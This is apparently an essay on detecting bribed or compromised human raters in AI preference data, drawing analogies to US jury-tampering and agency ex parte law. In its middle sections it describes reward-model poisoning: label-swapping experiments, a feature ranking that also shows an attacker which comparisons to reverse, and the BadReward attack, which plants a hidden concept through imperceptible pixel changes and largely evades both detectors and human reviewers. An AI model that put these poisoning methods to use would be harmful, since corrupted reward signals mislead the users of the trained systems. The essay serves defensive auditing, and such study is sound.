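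Removing inconsistent raters can also change the results. The less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average. When Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They leave open whether a model trained on the filtered data would be any better. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency, so a developer couldn't have used them to screen these people out when hiring.

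Ghafouri and colleagues point out that raters who consistently apply an unusual definition of "helpful" will pass every repeat test. So will a rater who always picks the accounting product. If a developer dropped the less consistent half of its 1,000 raters and all fifty bribed raters remained, the share of raters compromised on the product would rise from 5% to 10%.

Auditors can also swap the positions of the two answers or reword the prompt. This catches raters who always choose the answer on the left, but not a rater bribed to favor a product, who only has to look for the product's name.

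### Agreement corrected for chance

Two people who nearly always give the same answer will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, a statistic named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often two raters agree, and $p_e$ is how often they would agree if each gave each rating as often as before but chose independently. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0.

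Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had two AI models sort the same replies into categories. The models agreed on 95.8% of replies, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.77. These figures imply that the models would have agreed on about 82% of replies by chance, presumably because most replies belonged in one category.

Kappa is a poor detector of bribery because its correction for chance removes the bias that the bribe created. In the worked example, two honest raters agree on 52% of the product comparisons, while an honest rater and a bribed one agree on 40%. Both figures equal the agreement expected by chance, so kappa is 0 for both pairs. Two bribed raters always agree, but their kappa is undefined because the formula gives zero divided by zero.

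In real data, some comparisons would be easier than others, so honest raters would have a kappa above zero with one another, and a bribed rater might stand out a little. Copying is much easier to detect, because two raters who copy the same chatbot have a kappa of 1 even on close calls, where honest people should often disagree. A developer looking for copying should therefore investigate unusually high values as well as low ones.

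### Estimating each rater's errors

In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method for combining answers from people who make different kinds of mistakes. It first treats the majority choice on each item as the provisional truth. It then estimates an error table for each rater, which gives the probability that the rater records each answer when a particular answer is true. It uses these tables to recalculate how likely each answer is to be true, and repeats the last two steps until the results settle.

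For a comparison between A and B, the recalculation is

$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \frac{\pi_A}{\pi_B}\prod_j \frac{e_j(r_j \mid A)}{e_j(r_j \mid B)}$$

where $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ are how common each answer is overall, and $e_j(r_j \mid A)$ is the probability that rater $j$ would record the choice $r_j$ if A were right. Suppose A and B are equally common, a rater who is right 90% of the time chooses A, and two raters who are right 60% of the time choose B. The odds on A are $9 \times (2/3)^2 = 4$, so the method gives A an 80% probability although it lost the vote.

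This works well against a crude bribe if auditors apply it only to comparisons involving the product and record each choice as "product" or "rival". If a rater always chooses the product, whichever answer is right, the corresponding fraction in the formula is 1 and the rater's votes stop counting.

The method would miss the same rater if it were applied to the whole project. Suppose every comparison has a right answer, honest raters find it 90% of the time, and the product is the right answer in 40% of the comparisons that include it. The bribed rater would get about three fewer answers right out of 300 than an honest rater, so the estimated accuracy would fall only from 90% to 89%.

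The method also assumes that raters make mistakes independently. Raters who coordinate their choices break this assumption, and the method may score them as accurate because they agree with each other. On questions of taste, it would also count an honest minority's ratings as errors.

### How many ratings an audit needs

Auditors who already suspect the accounting company can count how often each rater chooses its product. Honest raters do so 40% of the time, and a discreet bribed rater might do so 60% of the time. To tell a rate of $p_1$ from an honest rate of $p_0$, an audit needs roughly

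$$n = \left(\frac{z_\alpha\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + z_\beta\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1 - p_0}\right)^2$$

ratings. The value $z_\alpha = 1.645$ limits false alarms to 5% of honest raters, and $z_\beta = 0.842$ gives the audit an 80% chance of catching a bribed one. For rates of 40% and 60%, the answer is about 37 ratings.

Under random assignment, each rater supplies only six ratings on the product, and even the specialists supply only 30 each.

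| Ratings tested | Choices of the product needed for a flag | Honest case flagged | Discreet bribery flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (one rater, random assignment) | 5 | 4% | 23% |
| 30 (one specialist) | 17 | 5% | 71% |
| 300 (fifty suspects together) | 135 | 4% | Over 99% |

Random assignment therefore limits the harm that bribed raters can do but makes each of them harder to identify. Pooling the suspects' ratings restores the test's statistical power, but the test can then show only that something is wrong with the group, and some of its members may be innocent.

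Auditors have to identify suspects using evidence other than the ratings, such as payment records or a colleague's report. Even if all 1,000 raters were honest, about 41 would choose the product at least five times out of six by chance. If auditors treated those raters as suspects and pooled their ratings, they would find that the group chose the product 85% of the time, which would look like overwhelming evidence of a conspiracy.

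Blatant bribery is easier to detect. An honest rater has only a 0.4% chance of choosing the product six times out of six, so a search for perfect records would flag all fifty of the original bribed raters and about four honest ones. But this works only when auditors know which product to examine. The same search across fifty topics of similar size would produce about 205 false alarms along with the fifty correct ones.

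### Raters who err together

Auditors may also be able to detect bribed raters because they make the same unusual choices. To test for this, auditors take the comparisons that two raters both judged, count how often both departed from the usual choice, and compare that count with the number expected if they had worked separately. Researchers have also developed tests for non-adversarial collusion, in which workers share answers without meaning to harm the project. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) cites several papers on the subject.

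When items are assigned at random, any given pair of raters rarely judges the same item. In the worked example, 100,000 comparisons with three raters each produce 300,000 pairings, spread over 499,500 possible pairs of raters. The average pair shares 0.6 comparisons across the whole project and 0.012 that involve the product, which is too few to test pairs individually.

A suspected group has more overlap in the comparisons its members rate. Across all pairs of the fifty bribed raters, two would judge the same comparison involving the product about 15 times. Honest raters would both choose the product in about two of those cases, while raters who always favour it would do so in all 15. Auditors can create more overlap by quietly giving every suspect the same twenty product comparisons.

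Raters may agree with one another, even in error, without any outside influence. Accountants rating answers about accounting software might agree because they know the software, and raters who misread the same guideline will make the same mistakes. Agreement is stronger evidence of influence if the suspected raters behave normally on other subjects and have no shared background that would explain their choices.

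### Before and after a known contact

When auditors know the date of a contact, they can compare raters with their own earlier work. They should also subtract any change among raters whom nobody contacted, because the product or the guidelines may have changed in the meantime:

$$D = (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{contacted}} - (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{others}}$$

Suppose the company wrote to the fifty raters halfway through the project, when they had supplied 150 of their 300 product ratings. The share of their ratings favoring the product then rises from 40% to 60%, while everyone else's rises from 40% to 45% because of a popular update. The difference between the two rises, $D$, is 15 percentage points, about 2.6 times its standard error. A difference that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

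A single rater has about three product ratings on each side of the date, far too few to detect a shift. Even with the whole group's ratings, a shift must be about 14 points or more for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it, so the test could easily miss the effect of a persuasive briefing.

An undiscovered earlier contact would contaminate the "before" ratings and shrink the difference. Auditors also have to fix the date of contact from messages or payments before they look at the ratings, because if they try many dates and keep the most striking one, they will probably find a jump somewhere. The difference can also reverse if raters who refused the bribe start marking the product down out of annoyance.

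### Looking for damage in the reward model

Auditors may find it easier to look for the effects of bad ratings in the reward model trained on them. But the model's overall accuracy is a poor indicator of bad ratings, as the poisoning experiments showed. When Wu swapped a random 10% of the labels in a public dataset of about 160,000 comparisons, a small reward model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points.

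Wu found that swapping about 16% of the preference labels halved the gap between the scores that a model with 86 million parameters gave to preferred and rejected answers. For a model with 2 billion parameters, it took about 33%. Swapping the labels on the closest 30% of comparisons reversed 40% of the smaller model's preferences on the test set, while swapping the clearest 30% reversed 23%. A bribed rating on a question that splits raters 60–40 would fall among the close comparisons, where swapped labels had more effect.

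McNemar's test can catch what the accuracy figure hides. Auditors run a clean reward model and a suspect one on the same test comparisons, then look only at the cases where they disagree. If the clean model alone is right in $b$ cases and the suspect model alone is right in $c$, the statistic is

$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

With 10% of labels swapped, Wu's averages imply that the two models disagree on about 966 of the 8,552 test comparisons and that the clean model is right 77 more times than the corrupted one. This gives a test statistic of about 6.1, above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. In Wu's trials, the test detected 10% corruption 64% of the time and 20% corruption every time. A second test, which compared groups of five reward models trained from different random starting points, also detected 10% corruption.

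Both tests require either a reward model known to be clean or the money to train several, and developers seldom have either. The tests would also need a test set about accounting software. In the worked example, the bribes change about 180 of 300,000 ratings, or 0.06%, a far smaller share than any Wu tested.

SAFER, a method from Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, examines the reward model's internal workings. It uses a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that breaks down a model's internal activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. A feature may correspond to a recognisable idea, such as refusing a dangerous request. Shi and colleagues trained reward models on about 102,000 safety comparisons, extracted 16,384 features, and gave each feature a score:

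$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C}$$

Here $h_i^+$ is the feature's total activity in the answers that raters chose, $h_i^-$ is its total in the answers they rejected, and $C$ is a constant that stops rarely active features from getting extreme scores. If $C$ is 100, a feature with totals of 300 and 100 scores 0.4. Shi and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate how relevant the highest-ranked features were to safety and kept 32 of them. They then ranked every comparison. A comparison ranked higher the more its chosen answer activated the safe features, and the less it activated the unsafe ones, relative to its rejected answer.

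The lowest-ranked comparisons are suspicious. Removing the bottom 4% raised the smaller reward model's safety score from 92.3 to 94.2 and the larger one's from 94.9 to 96.5, but removing more did not help further. The ranking would also help an attacker choose which comparisons to reverse. When Shi and colleagues reversed the top 0.5%, the smaller model's safety score fell to 83.1, while its score for ordinary chat barely changed. Reversing ten times as many comparisons at random did not lower the safety score.

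An auditor might use the same method to look for a feature that represents the accounting product, then trace the comparisons that reward it back to the raters. Nobody appears to have tried this on bought ratings, and Shi and colleagues tested only safety features. A strong feature wouldn't prove bribery, because honest raters would also produce one if they liked the product or saw it recommended in better-written answers.

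### Corruption that honest raters don't notice

If somebody has tampered with the software that records raters' choices, asking raters to check the records may not reveal it. Wu's experiment suggests that most would approve the false ones. Fifty participants each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers and explained some of their choices. In four cases per person, the page secretly displayed the answer they had rejected as the one they had selected. Participants failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps, an effect psychologists call choice blindness. In about a fifth of cases, they praised details that appeared only in the answer they had rejected.

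The page showed only one answer at a time, which made the swap harder to spot, but 11 of the 50 participants still noticed at least one. If raters on a real project noticed swaps at the same rate, an auditor who showed four altered choices to each of 20 raters would have a 99% chance of at least one objection. Asking many raters can therefore expose widespread tampering, but one rater's confirmation is very weak evidence that a rating wasn't altered. A fluent explanation of a choice isn't good evidence that the choice was honest.

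An attacker can also alter what raters see, without corrupting the raters or changing their recorded choices. *The Alignment Illusion* (Duan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with BadReward, an attack on models that turn text into images. The attacker changes the pixels of an attractive picture so slightly that people rarely notice, but enough that the reward model's image-processing component responds as if the picture contained another concept. The attacker then pairs it with a worse picture. Honest raters prefer the attractive one, so the reward model learns to reward that concept.

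Duan and colleagues tested whether poisoned data could make Stable Diffusion 3.5, an open image model, draw bald people when a prompt mentioned a CEO. When they trained the model with DPO, poisoning 2% of the data raised the share of bald CEOs from 9% to 92%. Their six statistical detectors caught fewer than 7% of the poisoned pairs at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of clean ones. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5%, the best detector caught 23.8%. The clean dataset had about 44,900 comparisons, so this detector would find roughly 210 of some 900 poisoned pairs and wrongly flag more than 2,200 clean ones.

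Human reviewers did no better, flagging only one of 120 altered pairs (0.83%) in a blind check. They also preferred the altered picture in 92% of pairs, so having a second panel re-rate the images would have confirmed the poisoned labels. The attacker needs a way to submit images and detailed knowledge of the image-processing component. The attack also depends on tiny changes to pixels, which have no obvious counterpart in text that raters read word by word. But every check on raters would miss this attack, because the raters have done nothing wrong.

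### False alarms

Like an identity check, a good audit can flag more honest raters than dishonest ones. Suppose a screen catches 80% of bribed raters and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. Among the 1,000 raters in the worked example, it will flag 40 of the 50 bribed raters and about 48 of the 950 honest ones, so fewer than half of the flagged raters will have been bribed.

If a fraction $\pi$ of raters are bribed, and the screen catches a share $s$ of them and flags a share $f$ of honest raters, the fraction of correct flags is

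$$\frac{s\pi}{s\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

| Raters screened | Bribed raters | Bribed raters flagged | Honest raters flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 4 | 50 | 7% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 40 | 48 | 46% |
| 200 specialists | 50 | 40 | 8 | 84% |

Every row uses the same screen, and only the proportion of bribed raters differs. Auditors never know that proportion in advance, so they can't tell from the screen alone whether most of the raters it flags were bribed. A flag therefore justifies little more than a closer look at a rater's work.

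The calculation also overstates the audit's effectiveness, because random assignment gives each rater too few product ratings for the audit to catch 80% of discreet bribed raters.

Testing the flagged raters again can clear most of the honest ones. The second test should use new ratings, because repeating it on the old ones would repeat the same mistakes. If it is as accurate as the first and its mistakes are independent, it will flag 32 of the 40 bribed raters again but only two or three of the 48 honest ones, so about 93% of the remaining flags will be correct. It will also wrongly clear eight bribed raters, leaving 18 of the original 50 undetected.

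## How courts treat private contact with jurors and officials

An audit can show that a group's ratings look odd, but rarely whether one offer changed one person's choice. Courts have the same difficulty with jurors, who deliberate in secret and give no reasons. American judges have argued for more than a century about who should lose when nobody can tell whether an outsider's words made a difference. The resulting rules are the most developed on this problem, but they don't bind companies that buy ratings.

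Lawyers use "prejudice" here to mean harm to one side's case. Under a presumption of prejudice, courts treat a contact as harmful unless someone shows that it was not. If the evidence is inconclusive, the side with the burden of proof loses.

### From Mattox to Remmer

In *Mattox v. United States* (1892), a bailiff told the jurors in a murder trial that the defendant had killed other people. The jurors also heard a newspaper article about the strength of the evidence while they were deliberating. The Supreme Court threw out the conviction. Hudson, Froehle and Thomas (2026), in *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, stress that the Court never asked whether the jury would have convicted anyway, a point that helps the convicted client they represent. But a passage they quote from the opinion shows that courts already disagreed. Some ordered a new trial whenever anyone had tampered with a jury,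 some did so unless the prosecution rebutted the inference of harm, and some required proof that tampering had occurred.

The Supreme Court later put the burden of rebuttal on the government in the case of Bones Remmer, a Nevada gambling-house operator tried for federal income tax evasion. According to *Remmer v. United States* (1956), a former craps dealer named Satterly visited a juror named Smith at home three weeks into the trial to discuss an insurance policy. Satterly said he knew Remmer well and claimed that Remmer had taken about $300,000 under the table in a sale and didn't dare touch it. He asked why Smith didn't make a deal with Remmer. Smith answered that he was on the jury and couldn't talk about the case.

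Smith reported the conversation to the trial judge, who gave him the impression that it was a joke. The judge nevertheless told the prosecutor, and they referred the matter to the FBI. An agent called on Smith at work during a recess in the trial. The FBI never interviewed Satterly during its investigation, and Smith didn't learn the outcome until a month after the trial. Nobody told the defence about the conversation or the investigation. Smith became foreman, and the jury convicted Remmer, who found out about the approach from a newspaper.

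The lower courts refused Remmer a new trial because he hadn't shown any harm. The U.S. Supreme Court set that ruling aside in *Remmer v. United States* (1954). It held that in a criminal case, any private communication with a juror during the trial about the matter before the jury is "presumptively prejudicial", unless it follows the court's rules and instructions and the parties know about it. The government can rebut this presumption, but the burden "rests heavily" on it, and the defendant must first have notice and a hearing.

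The justices also criticised the investigation. They said that a visit from an FBI agent during a trial is likely to affect a juror, whatever its purpose, and that the judge should not have decided the matter after hearing only from the prosecution. They sent the case back for a hearing in which all interested parties could take part.

The district judge held the hearing, called Smith "forthright and honest", and found no harm, but he considered only the FBI's visit and not Satterly's. When the case returned in 1956, the Supreme Court considered both. Smith had told a fellow juror on the drive home after the verdict that he had been under "a terrific pressure". The justices concluded that neither Smith nor anyone else could say the episode hadn't affected his freedom of action as a juror, and they ordered a new trial.

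The defendant got a new trial even though Smith had refused the offer and reported it to the judge, and even though the offer was an invitation to acquit. A juror who knows that the FBI is investigating a bribe may feel safer voting to convict. The Court didn't say this, but it would explain why an approach on the defendant's behalf could harm him.

### A hearing on actual bias

The U.S. Supreme Court was less willing to presume bias in *Smith v. Phillips* (1982). During a murder trial in New York, a juror applied for a job as an investigator with the District Attorney's office that was prosecuting the case. The two trial prosecutors learned of this more than a week before the trial ended but did not tell the judge or the defence, although three alternate jurors were available to replace him. After the verdict, the trial judge held a hearing and concluded beyond a reasonable doubt that the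 application had not influenced the result.

A federal court later ordered a new trial or the defendant's release. It accepted that nobody had proved the juror biased but reasoned that an average person in his position would expect the verdict to affect his application. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that the remedy for alleged juror bias is a hearing in which the defendant can try to prove actual bias. The majority reasoned that few trials would survive if courts had to order a new one whenever a juror was in a compromising position. It also rejected the argument that a juror's own account of his impartiality is inherently suspect.

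That last point is hard to reconcile with the 1956 decision, which overturned the verdict despite a finding that the juror was honest. But the cases differ in important ways. In *Phillips*, nobody approached the juror, who wrote the letter himself. The defendant was also challenging a state conviction in federal court, where judges had to presume that the state judge's findings were correct. The majority described the bribe in *Remmer* as presumptively prejudicial and called the hearing ordered there the right procedure. A lawyer can therefore read *Phillips* as keeping the presumption of prejudice when an outsider approaches a juror, or as replacing it with a hearing at which the defendant has to prove bias.

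Eleven years later, in *United States v. Olano*, the U.S. Supreme Court (1993) considered two alternate jurors who had stayed in the room during deliberations. The federal rules forbade this, but the defence hadn't objected at the time. The Court held that a presumption of prejudice does not change the "ultimate inquiry", which is whether the intrusion affected the jury's deliberations "and thereby its verdict". It accepted that some intrusions should be presumed prejudicial, but declined to presume harm from two silent alternates.

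Because the defence hadn't objected, the defendants had to show harm, and they lost because they had no evidence that the alternates had spoken or inhibited anyone. Justice Kennedy, who agreed with the result, remarked that the government would have found it very difficult to show the absence of harm if the defence had objected. The burden of proof might therefore have decided the case. Justice Stevens, dissenting with two colleagues, argued that some breaches of the jury's privacy damage the court system even if they don't harm the defendant.

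### What remains of the presumption

The Supreme Court has never overruled *Remmer*, but *Iceberg Ahead*, a law review article on outside contact with jurors, argues that the later cases cast doubt on the presumption and confused the lower courts. The article sorts those courts into three groups. Some keep the presumption for outside contacts, some treat such contacts as ordinary juror misconduct with no presumption, and others leave the matter to the trial judge's discretion.

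The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit, a region that includes Tennessee, differs most clearly from the others. It requires the defendant to prove actual prejudice, and it has acknowledged that no other circuit puts the burden of proving bias on the defendant at a *Remmer* hearing.

Its February 2026 decision in *United States v. Maund*, which Hudson and colleagues reprint with their petition, shows how little this may matter when the other evidence is strong. A jury convicted three men over a murder-for-hire plot. Two months later, court staff discovered that ten exhibits the judge hadn't admitted had gone to the jury room. In one recording, a defendant said that another defendant "didn't know" about the crimes. The trial judge ordered new trials because he thought the effect of the mistake was too hard to measure.

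In *Maund*, the Sixth Circuit reversed. It noted its own rule, a minority position, but did not decide whether the rule applied. The court reasoned that even if the government had to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the mistake was harmless, the properly admitted evidence was strong enough to meet that burden.

In 2026, however, the Ninth Circuit applied the *Remmer* presumption of prejudice to a case involving a biased juror, as Kim (2026) reports in *Ninth Circuit Announces Remmer Presumption of Prejudice Governs When Racially Biased Juror Participates in Deliberations*. The juror had made a hostile remark about people from Mexico and sat through nearly all the deliberations before the judge excused him or her. The appeals court held that the presumption applied even though the juror had left before the trial court accepted the verdict. This extends the presumption well beyond bribery,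 since the bias came from a juror rather than an outsider.

State courts have kept the presumption too. A well-known recent example is the case of Alex Murdaugh, a South Carolina lawyer whom a jury convicted in 2023 of murdering his wife and son. Bloomberg Government's *Alex Murdaugh Murder Conviction Tossed on Clerk Interference* reports that, about six months after the trial, he complained that the clerk of court, Rebecca Hill, had influenced the jurors.

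*South Carolina Supreme Court Announces Formal Adoption of Fourth Circuit's Three-Step Cheek Framework* (Ankney, 2026) describes the evidence. One juror testified that Hill had told the jury not to be "fooled" by the defence and to watch Murdaugh closely. A clerk from another county testified that Hill wanted to write a book about the case and had said a guilty verdict would sell more copies. Hill denied most of the jurors' accounts. She had an authorised role at the trial and, if the other clerk was right, a private interest in its result.

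The judge who heard Murdaugh's motion accepted that Hill had made some improper comments, but required Murdaugh to prove prejudice and refused a new trial. The state's supreme court unanimously reversed that decision in May 2026 and adopted a test from *United States v. Cheek*, a 1996 Fourth Circuit decision. The defendant must first show that the contact was more than innocuous. The court must then presume prejudice unless the prosecution proves there is no reasonable possibility that the contact influenced the verdict. Judges consider what the outsider said, when the jurors heard it, whether they discussed it, and how strong the prosecution's case was.

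The prosecution failed that test because its case was largely circumstantial, Murdaugh's credibility was central to his defence, and Hill had attacked that credibility while she was responsible for looking after the jury. Only some jurors recalled her remarks, but that didn't help the prosecution, because a defendant is entitled to impartiality from every juror. Prosecutors said they would try Murdaugh again, according to PBS's *Alex Murdaugh's murder convictions overturned in South Carolina Supreme Court ruling* (2026).

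Other state cases show that even ordinary contact can trigger the presumption. In *State v. Soto*, a Utah case summarised on Justia, a highway patrolman and a court technician shared a lift with jurors and told them, in effect, to find the defendant guilty and "hang him". The presumption applied, and the defendant got a new trial. In *State v. Camara* (2026), a juror overheard comments from the public gallery. The Utah Court of Appeals held that this also raised the presumption, and sent the case back for the trial court to decide whether the prosecution had overcome it.

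Prosecutors sometimes meet their burden under *Remmer* of showing that the contact was harmless. In *State v. Berrios*, a Connecticut robbery case, the defendant's mother approached a juror outside the courthouse and talked about the evidence. The state's highest court confirmed that *Remmer* remains good law but found that the prosecution had met that burden, and it upheld the conviction.

### What the prosecution has to disprove

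Courts that put the burden on the prosecution still disagree about what counts as harm. Hudson and colleagues say the First, Second and Ninth Circuits ask whether the contact affected the jury's deliberations, regardless of how strong the other evidence was. They say the Third, the Tenth and now the Sixth will overlook a contact if the defendant would have been convicted anyway, while the Fourth and Fifth list relevant factors without settling the question. These lawyers want the Supreme Court to take their case, so they have a reason to make the disagreement look sharp, but it does affect results. In one New York jury-tampering case, a federal judge ordered a new trial even though he described the evidence of guilt as overwhelming, and the Second Circuit upheld the order.

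Whether a conviction survives an outsider's contact with a juror can depend heavily on the rule the court applies. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the outsider's remark affected the juror's thinking and a 5% chance that it changed the verdict, though courts don't put numbers on these things. A defendant who must prove that the remark more likely than not affected the jury will lose. If the prosecution must rule out any reasonable possibility that the remark affected deliberations, the defendant should win. If the prosecution only has to show that the verdict would have been the same, it has a good chance of keeping the conviction.

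### What jurors may testify about

American courts mostly forbid asking jurors whether a private contact affected their verdict. The ban goes back to the 1785 English case *Vaise v. Delaval*, in which Lord Mansfield refused to accept jurors' sworn statements that they had decided the case by tossing a coin. When someone challenges a verdict, Rule 606(b) of the Federal Rules of Evidence now bars jurors from testifying about what happened during deliberations, the effect of anything on a juror's vote, or a juror's reasoning.

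Jurors may still testify that they received prejudicial outside information, that someone improperly put outside pressure on a juror, or that someone filled in the verdict form incorrectly. A juror can therefore report a bribe but can't say whether it affected the vote. The *Mattox* opinion made much the same distinction in 1892.

The Supreme Court has read these exceptions narrowly. In *Tanner v. United States* (1987), defence lawyers learned after a fraud trial that several jurors had been drinking during lunch breaks. One juror said he and three others had regularly smoked marijuana and he had seen two jurors use cocaine. The Court held that alcohol and drugs were not an "outside influence", so jurors couldn't testify about them to attack the verdict. It reasoned that jurors need to speak freely, that losing parties would otherwise pester them, and that verdicts have to be final. Lawyers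 can still question jurors before the trial, people in the courtroom can watch them during it, and other witnesses can give evidence of misconduct afterwards.

*Warger v. Shauers* (2014) applied the rule to a juror accused of hiding her bias. A man who had lost a leg in a traffic accident sued the other driver unsuccessfully. A juror then told the man's lawyer what the forewoman had said during deliberations: her daughter had caused a fatal crash, and a lawsuit would have ruined her daughter's life. The forewoman hadn't revealed this during jury selection. The Court unanimously refused to consider the juror's account because the forewoman's experience was part of what she brought to the jury, not outside information about this accident. Three years later, the Court made an exception for jurors who openly say that racial bias drove their vote to convict.

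In the Murdaugh case, the judge who refused a new trial had asked jurors whether Hill's comments influenced their verdicts and had relied on their answers. Ankney reports that the state's supreme court held those questions to be a legal error under South Carolina's version of Rule 606(b). It also overruled part of an earlier decision that had allowed them. The prosecution must now rebut the presumption without asking jurors whether the comments influenced them.

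Judges in this position have to estimate how the contact would have affected someone else. The Second Circuit, for example, considers its likely effect on a typical juror. The burden of proof matters more because the rule excludes the most direct evidence of both harm and harmlessness. The rule also makes the older cases an uncertain guide. In both *Remmer* and *Phillips*, the Supreme Court discussed what a juror had said about his own state of mind, and the Federal Rules of Evidence did not exist when it decided *Remmer*.

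### Private contact with officials

Government agencies also decide disputes, but their officials usually explain their decisions in writing and talk to outsiders as a normal part of their work. Congress dealt with private contacts in these cases mainly by requiring officials to disclose them.

Title 5, section 557(d) of the United States Code, added in 1976, covers formal proceedings, in which an agency must base its decision on the record of a hearing. Interested people outside the agency and officials involved in deciding a case may not privately discuss its merits with each other. An official who receives a forbidden message must put it and any reply on the public record, using a memorandum for anything spoken, so that the other parties can see it and answer. The agency can require a party that knowingly broke the rule to explain why it should not lose its claim as a result.

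*PATCO v. FLRA* (1982) is the leading case on what happens to a decision after such a contact. PATCO, the air traffic controllers' union, went on strike illegally in 1981, and the Federal Labor Relations Authority (FLRA) began proceedings to take away its right to represent controllers. While the case was pending, Albert Shanker, the president of a teachers' union, had dinner with a member of the Authority and argued against a severe penalty. The Authority revoked PATCO's status anyway. While reviewing the case, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard about possible private contacts and ordered a special hearing to establish the facts.

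The court disapproved of Shanker's conduct but let the Authority's decision stand. It asked whether improper contacts had "irrevocably tainted" the process, so that the result was unfair to an innocent party or to the public interest. It considered, among other things, how serious the contacts were, whether they might have influenced the decision, and whether the party that made them benefited. It also considered whether opponents didn't know what was said and so had no chance to respond, and whether sending the case back would serve any useful purpose. The judges thought mechanical rules had little place in such a judgment.

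The courts in *Remmer* and *PATCO* differed most on whether it mattered that nobody had benefited. Satterly's offer and Shanker's argument both favoured the side that lost. Remmer got a new trial because nobody could say that the approach had left the juror unaffected. In *PATCO*, one reason the court left the decision alone was that nobody had gained from the dinner. Part of the explanation may be that a reviewing court can examine an official's written reasons, whereas a jury's verdict gives it almost nothing to examine.

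### The rules side by side

| Rule | Trigger | Burden | Hearing | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mattox* (1892) | Outside remarks or material that tend to hurt the defendant reach the jury | The Court inferred harm from the nature of the material | The Court ordered none | New trial |
| *Remmer* (1954 and 1956) | Private contact with a juror about the case, outside the court's rules | The government must show that the contact was harmless | Yes, with notice to the defendant and all interested parties taking part | New trial unless the government rebuts the presumption |
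| *Smith v. Phillips* (1982) | A claim that a juror was biased | The defendant must prove actual bias | Yes, and a hearing after the trial is enough | New trial if the defendant proves bias |
| *Olano* (1993) | An intrusion to which the defence did not object at trial | The defendant must show an effect on deliberations and thereby on the verdict | The defendants never asked for one | The appeals court may correct the error |
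| Sixth Circuit's usual rule | A plausible claim that outside contact had a likely adverse effect on the jury | The defendant must prove actual prejudice | Yes | New trial if the defendant proves prejudice |
| *Cheek* test, as South Carolina applies it | Contact that was more than innocuous | The prosecution must rule out any reasonable possibility of influence | Jurors may describe the contact but not its effect on them | New trial unless the prosecution rebuts the presumption |
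| Section 557(d) | Private communication about the merits of a formal agency case | A party that knowingly broke the rule may have to justify keeping its claim | The section requires no separate hearing on the contact | Disclosure on the public record, and possible loss of the claim |
| *PATCO* (1982) | Improper private contact with agency decision-makers | No fixed burden, because the court weighs several considerations | The court ordered a special fact-finding hearing | The court may cancel the decision and send the case back if the taint is irrevocable |

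## Holding an inquiry when a rater has been contacted

The rules on jurors and officials do not bind AI developers, so they apply to raters only by analogy. Some developers and vendors have duties under European law on data protection and platform work, but those duties mostly protect raters' livelihoods rather than the feedback data.

Suppose one of the 200 specialists in the accounting example forwards the developer a message in which a stranger offers her $300 to favour the company's product. She says she refused. The developer has to decide what to do about her ratings, her job and the other 199 specialists, any of whom may have received the same offer and said nothing.

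### How far raters resemble jurors

Courts presume harm from a private contact largely because they have no good way to check for it. A jury gives one verdict without reasons, and nobody can rerun the trial without the bribe. A developer can resolve much of this uncertainty. It can give the same comparisons to another rater, compare the specialist's ratings from before and after the message, and limit its doubts to the 30 comparisons in which she judged the product. It can also ask her whether the offer changed her mind, which American courts mostly can't ask a juror. Her answer won't prove much, though, since people in Wu's experiment readily defended choices they had never made.

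In other ways, a rating project needs more protection than a trial. Remmer had lawyers who wanted his conviction overturned, but the shop owner whom a biased chatbot would mislead doesn't know the ratings exist, and neither does the rival software firm. The developer has paid for the data, the vendor wants to keep its client, and the rater wants to keep her job, so all three have some reason to hope the ratings are fine. A developer could compensate by assigning an employee to argue for exclusion on the users' behalf. The rater also has more at stake than a juror, because she may lose her job, while a juror whom the judge excuses goes back to work.

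How well the comparison holds also depends on which of Coyne's three jobs the raters do. If they extend the designers' judgment, the developer can overrule them without a hearing about the data. If they supply evidence, they are more like witnesses, and doubts about them affect how much weight their answers deserve. If they are a representative panel with authority to decide, they come closest to a jury.

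Coyne considers the objection that raters can't have authority over the designers who set up the process, and answers that governments create independent agencies to decide matters or even to supervise the government itself. A developer that investigated its own panel and removed the members it found suspect would undermine the panel's independence. In a project that gives raters this kind of authority, somebody outside the company should run the inquiry.

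### From the first report to the decision

South Carolina's test for jurors is whether a contact was more than innocuous. A rating project can be more specific and open an inquiry whenever an outside party offers a rater something of value or privately tells a rater how to judge. A journalist's question about pay wouldn't require an inquiry. If the ratings show an unusual pattern, the project should run another test before accusing anyone, because many raters flagged this way will be honest.

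In the European Union, an inquiry will often depend on a rater volunteering the message that contained an offer, because developers can't simply read raters' messages to find out who has received one. *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, bars platforms from using automated monitoring to process personal data about workers' private conversations. It also requires platforms to give workers a private channel for talking to one another and bars platforms from monitoring it.

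Once it has a report, the developer should save the relevant logs and quarantine the ratings by keeping them out of training until it decides what to do with them. It can then tell the affected raters what it is investigating and how to respond. A vendor that told only its client, or questioned raters without saying why, would repeat the mistakes of the *Remmer* investigation. If the offer might have come from a vendor manager, the developer should secure the records before telling the vendor.

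The developer could publish a short account of the contact and what it decided, without names, since it can't notify every future user of the chatbot. American agencies must similarly put forbidden private messages on the public record. Publication would let outsiders question a decision to keep the data, though it wouldn't give users a vote.

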